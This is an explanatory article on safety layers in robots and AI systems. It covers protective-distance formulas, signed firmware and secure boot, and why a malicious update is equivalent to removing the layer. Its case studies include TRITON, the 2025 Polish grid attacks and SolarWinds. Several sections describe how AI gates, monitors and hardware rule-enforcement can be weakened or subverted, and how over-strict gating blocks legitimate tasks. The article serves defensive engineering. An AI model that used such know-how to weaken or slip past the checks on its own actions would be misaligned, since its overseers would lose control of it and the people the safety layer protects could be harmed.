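# Updating the safety rules and firmware of AI systems and robots: signing, audit and certification

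## What is a safety layer, and what can an update change in it?

Many machines, and a growing number of AI systems, have a main controller and a smaller safety layer. The main controller does the work, such as planning a robot arm's path, steering a vehicle or choosing a software assistant's next step. The safety layer is the code, rules and settings that enforce certain conditions independently of the main controller, blocking dangerous actions even when the main controller commands them. Engineers also call such layers safety controllers, monitors, shields or guardrails. Like other software, the safety layer needs updates. An update can repair the layer, but it can also make the layer permit actions it used to block, and the machine may still work as before.

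The safety layer enforces safety invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every moment. For example, a robot arm must be still before a person can reach it, and an assistant must never transfer more than a fixed sum to one recipient in a day. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a condition has this form: every sequence of actions that breaks it must contain a point after which nothing can undo the breach. The daily limit passes because a specific transfer exceeds it. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails because a missing confirmation could still arrive. A checker that acts before each payment cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot recall a payment already sent, and holding payments back would also block legitimate ones.

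The safe set contains all the states that the invariants permit. A state consists of the quantities that matter for safety, such as positions and speeds, or the sums already spent today. Control engineers often describe the safe set with a single function h of the state, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) defines h as the smallest distance that would arise between person and robot during an emergency stop, minus a margin. To keep the robot inside the set, it requires that h fall no faster than a fixed multiple of its own value. h may therefore fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, but more slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. If some available command always satisfies this condition, a robot that starts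 in the safe set never leaves it.

### One part proposes, another decides

In the usual arrangement, a complex controller proposes an action, and a small checker permits it, corrects it or stops the machine. The checker only has to recognise what is outside the safe set. This is a far smaller job than doing the task well, and engineers can test and analyse the checker much more thoroughly than the controller.

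Parma and colleagues built two such arrangements for a UR10e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, using a camera and a radar sensor to track the person nearby. The simpler one takes the acceleration that the main controller requests and looks for the closest acceleration that satisfies the condition on h, so it alters dangerous requests but leaves harmless ones almost unchanged. The other can also slow the arm along its planned path, and it brakes as hard as the motors allow if a sensor delay or a sudden obstruction leaves no acceptable command.

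Ray's example is an AI assistant that sends email and moves money. A gate outside the language model receives each proposed tool call (a request to an external program, such as a bank's) and allows, blocks or replaces it. To enforce the daily limit, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if it keeps the total within the cap. After the user revokes access, the gate lets nothing more out. A program can look up the facts needed for both rules. A third rule, against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, depends on a judge that scores how likely a text is to contain such data, and the judge makes mistakes. The gate's guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the answers it receives.

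In robots steered by an AI model, filtering language cannot replace checking the motion itself. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in such robots, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction without a single harmful word can still produce a hazardous movement. They argue for checks during execution and for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. They divide a robot into four layers, from sensors and motors at the bottom to cloud services at the top, and place the delivery of updates over the network in the top layer. This matters for the meaning of "independently", because a checker may be independent of the main controller while the arm moves and still receive its software from the same server through the same channel.

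### A robot arm that must stop in time

Take an arm that works beside people without a fence. Its invariant is that it stands still before a person can reach it, a method that robot engineers call speed and separation monitoring. In industry, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the usual version is a light curtain around the workspace, which stops the robot when somebody crosses it. The arm in this example has a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest person. The safety layer compares this distance with a protective distance S and starts to brake as soon as the person is closer than S. A simplified formula for S is

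S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

with these terms:

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, 1.6 m/s.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person crosses the limit until the brakes act, 0.1 s.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the first braking to standstill, 0.4 s.
- v_r is the arm's speed towards the person, 1.0 m/s.
- B is the braking distance, which the arm covers while it slows down, 0.2 m.
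- C is a margin for errors of measurement and for a hand that gets past the sensor before detection, 0.1 m.

The person covers 0.8 m in the half second before the arm stops. The arm moves 0.1 m during the reaction time and another 0.2 m while braking. Adding the margin brings S to 1.2 m.

The full formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) reproduce it in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*. The protective distance is the sum of six contributions: the person's movement, the robot's movement during the reaction time, its stopping distance, the intrusion distance (how far a body part can enter the sensing field undetected), the uncertainty in the person's position, and the uncertainty in the robot's position. The short formula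 combines the last three into C and replaces speeds that vary over time with constants. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives the conditions under which constant speeds are acceptable, chiefly that the robot keeps its speed during the reaction time and then slows evenly. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses nearly the same short formula, which also gives 1.2 m with the numbers above.

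The values are realistic. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 m/s as the figure to use when no sensor tracks the person's speed, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reports a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.43 s. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into the second part of its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-2:2025. The separation distance has its own normative annex there, which anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow.

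A cleverer layer slows the arm instead of waiting for the last moment to stop it. The same relation, solved for the arm's speed, gives the highest speed permissible at a measured distance d:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − a T_r − v_h

Here a is the arm's deceleration, which is 2.5 m/s² both in the example and in the experiments of Parma and colleagues. The arm may move at up to 1.0 m/s at a distance of 1.2 m and up to 0.3 m/s at 0.5 m, and it must stand still at 0.26 m. The arm's safe set is therefore a region of permissible pairs of distance and speed, and every number in the formula affects the region's boundary.

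### What an update can alter

An update can change six parts of a safety layer, and only the first is what most people mean by software. The fifth is firmware, the low-level software that is stored in a device and runs its hardware. Firmware often includes the safety layer itself.

| Part | In the robot arm | In the payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's code | The comparison of distance with S, and the command to brake | The program that allows, blocks or replaces a tool call |
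| The rules | Which situations call for slowing and which for a full stop | Daily cap, approved recipients, revocation |
| Numerical settings | v_h, T_r, T_s, C | The amount of the cap; the score at which the judge blocks |
| Sensor calibration and other inputs | The scanner's alignment; the recorded position of the tool's tip | The clock that decides when a new day begins |
| The firmware beneath | Software in the scanner, the motor drives and the safety processor | The operating system and libraries under the gate (the nearest equivalent) |
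| The keys | Those that decide which later updates the arm accepts | Those that decide which later rule files the gate accepts |

A change in one part can make another part wrong. Suppose new scanner firmware recognises people more reliably but takes 0.1 s longer. The rules and settings are unchanged, but the reaction time is now 0.2 s and the person and the arm together cover another 0.26 m before braking starts. The correct S is now 1.46 m, so a layer that still brakes at 1.2 m brakes too late. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that this is why ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508, the general standards for safety-related control systems, require validated worst-case times. Calibration has similar effects. If the layer's record of a tool is 10 cm too short, the arm reaches 10 cm further than the layer calculates.

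Unlike a change to the other parts, a change to the keys may not affect the arm's movements for months, but it determines whose updates the arm will accept from then on.

### Settings as a kind of code

A safety layer's settings file needs about as much care as its program, because the settings determine where a robot arm stops. Companies often treat the file more lightly because it is short and a technician can edit it on site without a programmer. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while the outer field is clear, slows in proportion as a person crosses it, and stops when the person enters the inner field. The paper's tool records where people walk, proposes a new safety configuration, and compares it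 with the old one in cost, cycle time and use of space. This is a legitimate purpose, but the same kind of edit could shrink the inner field and, without any change to the program, let the arm keep moving towards a person it would previously have stopped for.

There is a steady commercial reason to make such edits. In a 15,000-second simulation, Parma and colleagues found that an arm under the classical speed limit finished 41 rounds of its task, while an arm under one of their filters, which may steer it off its path to avoid the person, finished 994. Editing a single number can also change the arm's behavior, because one coefficient in their filters sets how aggressively the arm may approach the minimum distance before the filter intervenes.

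Honest errors get through too, since a wrong number looks much like a right one. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a protective distance of 0.236 m, before any allowance for the sensors, for a UR10e moving at 5 m/s with a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm, which raises the protective distance to about 0.44 m. The error is harmless in a textbook illustration, though in a settings file it would put the stopping line some 20 cm too close.

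The standards have begun to treat settings accordingly. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The 2011 edition required only a general level of reliability in the control system. The 2025 edition has sections on the configuration of safety functions, which call for checksums (short numbers computed from the settings and used to detect changes), identifiers and protection against unauthorised alteration. It also requires an assessment of cyber threats, which the 2011 edition did not cover. These requirements are harder to meet because a robot's code and settings can come from different firms. The manufacturer supplies the robot and its code, but the integrator, the firm that installs the robot in a particular plant, fits the safety functions to that plant.

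### Hashes, signatures and secure boot

A device relies on cryptography to check a file, because the file's name and its sender's address are easy to fake. A hash is a short value computed from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one, so the hash serves as a fingerprint. A hash alone proves little, because an attacker who replaces the file can compute a new hash and replace that too. A plain checksum has the same weakness, and it is also easier to deliberately construct a different file that matches it.

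A digital signature closes the gap with a pair of keys. The private key stays with the signer; the public key, which can be known to everyone, sits in the device. Nobody can feasibly work out the first from the second. MITRE's *MID-026*, an entry on firmware updates in the American research organisation's catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

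1. The manufacturer computes the hash of the complete firmware file.
2. It signs this hash with its private key and sends the signature along with the file.
3. The device computes the hash of the file that has arrived.
4. With the public key, the device checks that the signature belongs to exactly this hash, and refuses the file if it does not.

Secure boot repeats such a check every time the device starts. A small program, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, verifies the signature of the next program before running it. That program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the safety layer. If a program fails the check, the device does not run it. This catches changes that bypassed the update procedure, for instance when someone opens the device and writes directly to the memory chip.

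A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact file, not that the arm will stop in time. It also covers only the data that was hashed. MITRE recommends signing the entire firmware file, but if v_h and C are in a separate file that the signature doesn't cover, anyone who can write to that file can change them, and the firmware's signature will still be valid and secure boot will still succeed. Settings need to be signed separately or included in the signed file.

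A device's update authority is the person, group or key whose approval makes the device accept an update. In the simplest case, it is one private key held by the manufacturer. A robot arm whose settings can be changed with a technician's password has a second update authority, even if nobody planned it, and the technician has as much control over the arm's stopping distance as the manufacturer does.

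### Why not make the layer permanent?

Most of the safety layer needs to be updatable, even though updates carry such power. Putting it in memory that nobody can rewrite would preserve every defect for the life of the machine, and a defect in a safety layer is itself a danger. Updates are also needed when the workplace changes, because a new walkway past the arm or a heavier tool on its wrist can create a hazard that the original settings never covered. ISO notes that the sources of hazard are often unique to each robot application. A few functions can be permanently fixed, as with a steel end stop that limits how far a joint can turn.

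The cryptography a device relies on can also become insecure. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function, so a device that can verify only SHA-1 signatures relies on a broken hash function until someone updates the verifying code. Laws and standards also change while machines are in service. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 contained nothing on cybersecurity, so if the owner of an arm installed under it later has to meet the newer requirements, parts of the safety layer may have to change. To make any of these repairs, a manufacturer has to build in a way to update the safety layer, and someone has to control access to it.

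## Why does a malicious update amount to removing the safety layer?

Someone who can get a device to accept an update has no need to defeat its safety layer, because the update can change what the layer enforces. The argument for treating a malicious update as a removal has three premises:

1. The safety layer guarantees that the machine stays in the safe set, whatever the main controller commands.
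2. The device enforces the code and rules that it last accepted.
3. Whoever can get an update accepted can choose that code and those rules, including a rule that permits everything.

A safety layer's guarantee holds only against people who cannot get an update accepted. The layer can be no more secure than its update path, and it can be less secure if, for instance, a flaw in its code lets an intruder stop it.

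### What the guarantee covers

A safety layer exists to provide this guarantee. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on such layers, explains that the guarantee lets engineers put advanced controllers into service sooner, because safety no longer depends on the controller always working correctly.

Ray defines a gate around an AI assistant as sound if, for every possible stream of proposed actions, the actions it lets through never break the policy. This covers proposals from a faulty model and from a model under an attacker's control. But the definition takes the policy as given. No action can break a policy that permits everything, so a gate with that policy is sound even though it protects nobody.

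*Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for self-driving cars, says a monitor can be relied on only if it is properly isolated and its check is sufficient for safety. Isolation keeps the main controller from tampering with the check, but it does not protect against a malicious update, which arrives through the channel the manufacturer built for changing the check.

### What a device learns from a valid update

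*CASU* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a design for small embedded devices that blocks every change to the software while the device runs, except through an authenticated update. This prevents intruders from injecting code into a running program. But once the device has accepted a malicious update, the design protects it in the same way as a legitimate one.

Feng and colleagues locate the danger at the point where files from a remote server become trusted control logic on the robot. The usual checks at this point cover where a file comes from and whether it arrived intact. *ScalOTA* (2023), a scheme for updating car software, is typical. It lists six safety properties: that updates come only from trusted producers, that nobody alters an update, its dependencies, the dependency list or a bundle of updates, and that the car's control units never deliver an old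 version. None of these properties covers what the update makes the car do.

The same is true of a proposed tamper-resistant processor that would be attached to AI chips to enforce agreed rules on how developers use them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the processor's acceptance check as a short program, which accepts new firmware once enough authorised signers have signed its hash. The program doesn't examine the rules inside the file, so if enough signers sign a file that switches off every rule, it passes just as a defect repair would. The companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), equates firmware updates with rule changes.

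An accepted update can change who may approve later ones, which Petrie and Aarne allow deliberately, so a single successful update can be enough for an attacker to take over the device permanently.

People other than the legitimate keyholder can get an update accepted. They include a thief with a copy of the key and a technician whose password opens the settings file. Petrie and Aarne note that on some devices, an attacker with physical access can also do it by replacing the firmware and disturbing the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. A device that compared new rules with old ones before installing them would restrict what all these people could do, but only if they could not also update the program that makes the comparison.

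### When is a layer weaker than before?

Let S be the safe set before an update and S′ the safe set after it. (From here on, S stands for a set of states, and the robot arm's protective distance is written out in full.) The loss, S′ \ S, is the set of all states that the layer used to block and now permits. An update is a weakening update if its loss contains at least one state.

In the simplest case, S lies inside S′, so the new layer permits everything the old one did and more. An update can also loosen one rule and tighten another, so that the two sets overlap but neither contains the other. This still weakens the layer, because the tightened rule does not protect anyone from what the loosened rule now permits. Complete removal is the extreme case, in which S′ contains every state the machine can reach.

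An update can enlarge the set of states that a safety layer treats as safe by deleting or loosening a safety rule, but also by overstating what the machine can do. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) expresses safety as a list of inequalities on the spacecraft's state. A state that satisfies them now belongs to the safe set only if the spacecraft can go on satisfying them, which depends on the commands available. An update that overstates how hard the thrusters can push can therefore make the layer treat more states as safe, even if the inequalities stay the same.

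An attacker needs an update to permit only one previously blocked state that is harmful and can actually occur. Some updates that weaken the safety layer permit no such state. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes methods that continuously measure a person's pose, calculate everywhere the person and the arm could reach, and let the arm keep working with the person only about 0.2 m away. An update that replaced a fixed protective distance with such a method would permit many states that the old layer blocked, and could still be safe. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the other method in ISO/TS 15066, power and force limiting, under which a moving arm may touch a person as long as the energy it transfers stays below a threshold. Comparing the states that the old and new layers permit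 shows where protection was lost, but judging whether anyone can get hurt there requires knowledge of the machine and its surroundings.

### One changed number in the robot arm

Suppose an update changes a single setting of the robot arm. It lowers v_h, the speed at which the layer assumes a person approaches, from 1.6 to 0.4 m/s. The protective distance falls from 1.2 m to

0.4 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 m

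People in the plant still walk at 1.6 m/s. When someone walks towards the arm while it moves towards them at 1.0 m/s, the safety layer now does nothing until they are 0.6 m apart. The arm then needs half a second to stop, and in that time the person would cover 0.8 m and the arm 0.3 m, a total of 1.1 m. Because this is more than the 0.6 m between them, they collide about 0.24 s after the gap reaches 0.6 m, when the arm has slowed only to about 0.65 m/s.

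For the version of the layer that slows the arm as a person comes closer, the formula for the highest permissible speed gives these values:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed before the update | Highest speed after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0 (standstill) | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.18 m/s | 0.66 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.41 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

The loss is every speed between the two columns. At 0.6 m, for example, the loss covers speeds above 0.41 m/s, up to and including 1.00 m/s.

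The safety layer still measures the distance, compares it with the protective distance, brakes when the measured distance is too short, and reports no fault. If the update was properly signed, the settings file is valid and secure boot succeeds. The calculation is correct for people who approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, whose experiments assumed a maximum of 2 m/s, states that the robot can stop in time only if nobody exceeds the assumed speed. This is why standards fix the value. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855, which governs the placing of light curtains and similar devices, uses the same 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm.

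A quick test on site could easily miss the change. If the scanner measures accurately, the weakened arm still stops in time for anyone who approaches at less than 0.6 m/s, because the margin for errors is then unused. A technician who moves a hand slowly towards the arm sees it stop and may conclude that the protection works.

In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure "constraint-channel subversion". The monitor keeps enforcing a formally valid set of rules, but someone has corrupted their meaning. Their examples are mostly instructions that override a robot's rules while it is running. An update can do the same, and the change can persist after a restart. If an update to the payments assistant raises the daily cap for each recipient from €500 to €50,000, the gate still adds up every transfer correctly and blocks the one that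 would exceed the cap, but a thief may already have taken a hundred times as much as the old cap allowed.

### Is a weakened layer as bad as no layer?

A partly weakened safety layer still helps prevent accidents, but it is much less useful against an attacker. The altered arm still stops for people who approach slowly, and fewer dangerous states usually mean fewer injuries. An attacker, however, can look for the dangerous states that remain, and one who also controls the main controller can steer the machine into them. The guarantee covers everything the main controller might command, so a single command that leads to harm refutes it. The attacker doesn't even need to steer the altered arm, because somebody will sooner or later walk up to it at a normal pace.

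This reply shows only that the guarantee is gone, not how many people get hurt. If no harmful state in the loss can occur, for instance because the arm stands behind a locked fence that stops it whenever somebody opens the gate, the attacker gains nothing by lowering v_h. A malicious update is therefore strictly equivalent to removing the safety layer as far as the guarantee is concerned, but only approximately equivalent in the harm it causes.

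A machine with a good main controller may run for years without its safety layer and hurt nobody. Those years are evidence that the controller works well, but they are little evidence about the layer, which is there for the occasions when the controller fails. Ray ran an AI assistant through 949 test episodes with attacks designed to misuse it. The attack succeeded in 45 episodes (4.7%) without a gate and in 4 with the stricter of two gates. Yet somebody who watched ten of the ungated episodes would have had a better than even chance of seeing no successful attack.

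Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI systems that modify themselves in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that tests of present behavior do not certify the system that will exist after the next modification, and that the component that decides which modifications to accept needs its own protection. Their case supports the argument but is more extreme, because the system itself proposes the changes. Liu and colleagues draw a practical consequence for robots that use a predictive model as a safety checker. They want engineers to test the checker separately from the controller it supervises, and to count how often it predicts a safe outcome when the real outcome is unsafe. They report that no public benchmark provides the records needed for this.

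The best objection is that a separate, hardwired stop survives the update. If a circuit that no software can change keeps the machine within a set of states H, then after a malicious update the machine can reach only states in both S′ and H. If H excludes every harmful state, the attacker cannot make the machine reach one. The argument then applies only to the protection that updates can change.

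In practice H is usually coarse. A steel end stop doesn't detect people. An emergency stop button works only if somebody presses it, and in the example contact occurs a quarter of a second after the person crosses the limit. A light curtain around the whole workspace does protect people, but it stops the arm whenever anyone enters, which plants install separation monitoring to avoid.

Updates can also change some stops that look hardwired. In the laser-scanner cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, the edge of the inner field is set in a configuration. Even if the stop signal travels through a dedicated wire, an update that moves this edge changes when the scanner sends the signal.

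Software can also have a permanent minimum. Petrie and Aarne consider a basic set of rules for AI chips that no later update could revoke. They find the right level hard to set, since a very low minimum is almost the same as none and a high one leaves little room to change the rules later. The main drawback is that nobody could repair a security flaw in the permanent part without the chip users' cooperation.

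A last objection is that weakening the safety layer can be worse than removing it, because people notice a removal. If the arm's safety layer is missing, the motor drives may not start, a warning light may come on, or the operator may put up a fence. A weakened layer gives no such signal, so people continue to work at distances that only the old settings made safe. Liu and colleagues call the comparable failure of a predictive checker a "false certificate of safety". If weakening causes injuries at a tenth of the rate that removal would, but goes unnoticed for more than ten times as long, it causes more injuries. An attacker who wants to do harm therefore has a reason to leave the layer running. People discovered the 2017 TRITON attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers because those controllers shut the plant down.

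### Attacks on the running layer, old errors and excessive strictness

Other failures of a safety layer, such as an attack on it while it runs, resemble a malicious update but call for different remedies. Liu and colleagues describe a mobile robot whose safety checker predicts the next three seconds before it approves a movement. An attacker puts a specially designed sticker near a glass door, the checker fails to recognise the obstacle, and the robot drives into the door. The checker's code and rules are unchanged, and removing the sticker ends the attack. A malicious update stays until somebody replaces it, and it can reach every robot of the same type in one night.

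Feng and colleagues therefore list different countermeasures for the two. Against compromised firmware or controllers, they recommend secure boot, signed firmware, checks that commands stay within a permitted range, and hardware interlocks, which are circuits that block a movement regardless of the software. Against a compromised update, they recommend signatures, blocking the installation of older versions, testing the update in a simulation, and proof afterwards of what the device is running. An attacker may combine the two routes, since a flaw in a running program can expose the password that opens the update path. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), which describes ten vulnerabilities in AI-controlled robots, warns that weaknesses in such peripheral parts can undermine safety even when the AI model behaves as intended.

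A rule may also have been wrong from the start. The distance that ISO 13855 prescribes between a light curtain and a hazard works for a stationary machine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid robot can walk towards the curtain, so its speed adds to that of the approaching person. If the robot walks at 0.5 m/s and takes one second to stop, a distance that ignores its movement can be up to half a metre too short. The harmful state was in the set S before any update, so comparing the old and new rules would not reveal it.

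In this case, an update fixes the problem. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) observes that when new kinds of failure appear, engineers may have to rewrite a monitor's specification or reconsider the assumptions under which it was sound.

Finally, an update can make the rules so strict that the machine has no safe action left. Suppose an update forbids the arm from braking harder than 0.5 m/s², to protect fragile workpieces. This is a tightening update, because it only adds a restriction. But the arm now needs 2 s and 1.0 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, instead of 0.4 s and 0.2 m, so the protective distance should increase from 1.2 m to about 4.6 m. If it doesn't, the arm hits people it would previously have stopped for.

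The danger is greater for machines that cannot stop immediately. A humanoid robot has to keep its balance while it stops, and the time this takes depends on where it is in its stride. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as its running example. This system takes over the controls when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. A rule that forbade steep climbs would prevent the manoeuvre that saves the crew.

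Stricter blocking can make a software assistant less safe in some cases. In Ray's theory a blocked action has no outside effect and so can never break a policy, but the theory leaves out delays and repeated attempts, which matter in practice. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it, because blocking one action changed what the assistant tried next. The same gate blocked 78% of all calls and, in the 949 episodes, reduced the share of tasks completed from 25% to 18%. Users usually notice excessive strictness quickly because the machine stops doing its job, so it is a poor way to cause hidden harm. It can still injure someone before they notice, so an update that tightens the rules needs its own safety check.

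## How have safety functions been weakened through updates?

In the known cases, either the maker changed the software itself, or an outsider did so without a signing key or by breaking into the maker's release process. Only some of this software was a safety layer in the strict sense. The rest controlled exhaust gases, applied a traffic rule or monitored office networks, but a malicious update to a safety layer could arrive by the same routes.

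The cases are also a biased sample. Engineers found TRITON, the attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, because the malware had bugs, and regulators caught Volkswagen because researchers had measured exhaust on the road. Any such list would omit an update that weakened a safety function, worked as intended and escaped measurement.

### TRITON: an outsider without a key

Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers work separately from the computers that run a plant, and shut it down when pressure, temperature or some other quantity becomes dangerous. According to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by an industrial security company, each controller handles faults by having three processors run the same logic and vote on the result, and it drops a processor that disagrees with the other two. This voting doesn't catch a malicious program that all three processors run.

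In June 2017 a Triconex controller shut down part of a plant in the Middle East, although everything seemed to be working normally. E&E News, an American energy news service, identified the plant in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and then in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again. This time the engineers searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. They then found the files of the malware that researchers call TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan, which had altered at least six controllers.

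*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes how the attackers first loaded a program onto the controller from a computer on the safety network, much as an engineer would load new shutdown rules. The program then inserted extra code into the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory and disabled a check that compares this copy with the stored original. The attackers could then read and rewrite the controller's memory at any time. This gave them the same power as a malicious firmware update, although they had not sent an official update.

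Bugs in the TRITON malware exposed the attackers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the bugs caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and the plant went into its safe state. So the controllers were reacting to the malware, not to a dangerous pressure or temperature. In an indictment unsealed in March 2022 and summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed TRITON to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to be running normally.

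The known harm was more than a week of lost production after the August shutdown. One of the investigators told a conference that the worst case would have included explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. Dragos was more cautious about how close the attackers had come. A plant has other protections besides its safety controllers, and causing physical damage takes detailed knowledge of the particular process, so a shutdown is far easier to cause than an explosion. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had also developed a way to disrupt the plant's main controls. If they had such a tool, they could have pushed the plant towards a dangerous state and kept the safety controllers from responding, but nobody has published it.

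### The key switch and the disputed flaw

Each controller has a physical key switch that allows changes to its program in the "program" position and blocks them in the "run" position. *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial systems, states that the malware could install itself only with the switch set to "program". E&E News likewise reports that the attackers could overwrite only controllers left in that position. The plant had left at least six controllers in "program", and setting them to "run" would have stopped this attack.

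The key switch only prevents new programs from being loaded. CISA found that once the extra code was in the firmware, the controller carried out the attackers' commands in every key position. A technician who noticed the mistake and turned the key back to "run" would have blocked new programs but not the attackers' commands.

Other safeguards were missing or weak. A poorly configured firewall let the attackers into the office network, and from there they reached the safety network. The controllers' programming protocol did not require authentication. Owners could restrict which network addresses could connect, but that did not help against someone who had taken over the engineers' workstation. According to Dragos, plants connect their safety controllers to other networks because sharing wiring and sensor data saves money. A stricter firewall can let data out of the safety network but no programming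 commands in. Engineers then have to walk to a particular workstation to change the safety logic, which is a minor inconvenience because such changes are rare. ICS-CERT also passes on Schneider's recommendation to show operators an alarm whenever a key switch is in the "program" position.

Early and later analyses differ on whether TRITON exploited a flaw in the Schneider controller it attacked. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that it did not. A Schneider manager said at a 2018 conference that it did, and the government reports support him. ICS-CERT lists two flaws that government analysts and Schneider discovered in firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4 while investigating the malware, and states that the malware specifically targets them. CISA describes how the attack uses a previously unknown weakness to gain privileges that ordinary programs on the controller do not have.

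The attackers could load a program onto the controllers with only access to the safety network and a key switch in the wrong position, but they had to exploit a flaw to alter the firmware. Dragos's analysts may have seen the first step and missed the second because they had not received two of the four program files that the attackers uploaded.

Schneider fixed the vulnerability in June 2018 with version 11.3. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that plants were still using older, vulnerable versions. Plants that delay the update leave their safety systems open to attackers who have already shown they can alter them. The FBI also reported that after the August shutdown the intruders had broken into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded.

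### Poland, 2025: a check that nobody had switched on

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

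SecurityWeek reports that the attackers at the wind and solar farms loaded malicious firmware onto remote terminal units made by Hitachi Energy, which pass measurements and commands between a farm and the grid operator. The attackers logged in with the factory-set credentials. The units had a security feature meant to block malicious firmware, but it was switched off. Even if it had been on, it might not have stopped the attack, because the units had a known flaw that allowed unsigned updates.

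This attack was easy to notice because the damaged units stopped communicating. The grid operator could no longer control the farms remotely, though CERT Polska found no direct effect on the electricity they were producing at the time. TRITON's makers, by contrast, wanted the altered controllers to appear to work normally.

A remote terminal unit is not a safety layer, but the attackers also targeted protection relays, which disconnect lines and equipment when the current or voltage becomes dangerous. They reached the relays through another default account that the manufacturer advises its customers to disable. The missing safeguards were ordinary: new passwords, an enabled signature check, and a fix for the flaw in that check.

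### An outsider inside the maker's release process

An attacker who alters software before its maker signs it doesn't have to steal the signing key or defeat the signature check. Between March and June 2020, the American company SolarWinds distributed updates to Orion, its network-monitoring software, that contained a back door. Intruders had broken into the system that builds Orion from its source code, and their malware replaced part of that code during the build. SolarWinds then signed the updates as usual, so a signature check on a customer's computer would not have blocked them.

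The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version, but the intruders followed up on far fewer. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The harm was espionage, and Orion is not a safety layer, but the same method would work on other software. An intruder in the same position at a robot manufacturer could have changed a stopping distance. SolarWinds lacked a check that compared the software it signed with a copy built separately from the source code its developers had reviewed.

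A second indictment in the Department of Justice announcement describes an earlier campaign involving industrial control systems. It alleges that between 2012 and 2014, officers of Russia's Federal Security Service broke into the networks of companies that make these systems and hid malware called Havex in legitimate software updates, which customers then unknowingly downloaded. Prosecutors say the officers and their associates used these updates and other means to install malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad. The alleged purpose was lasting access that would let Russia disrupt or damage the systems when it chose. The charges for this period describe back doors and network scanning, not the disabling of a safety function.

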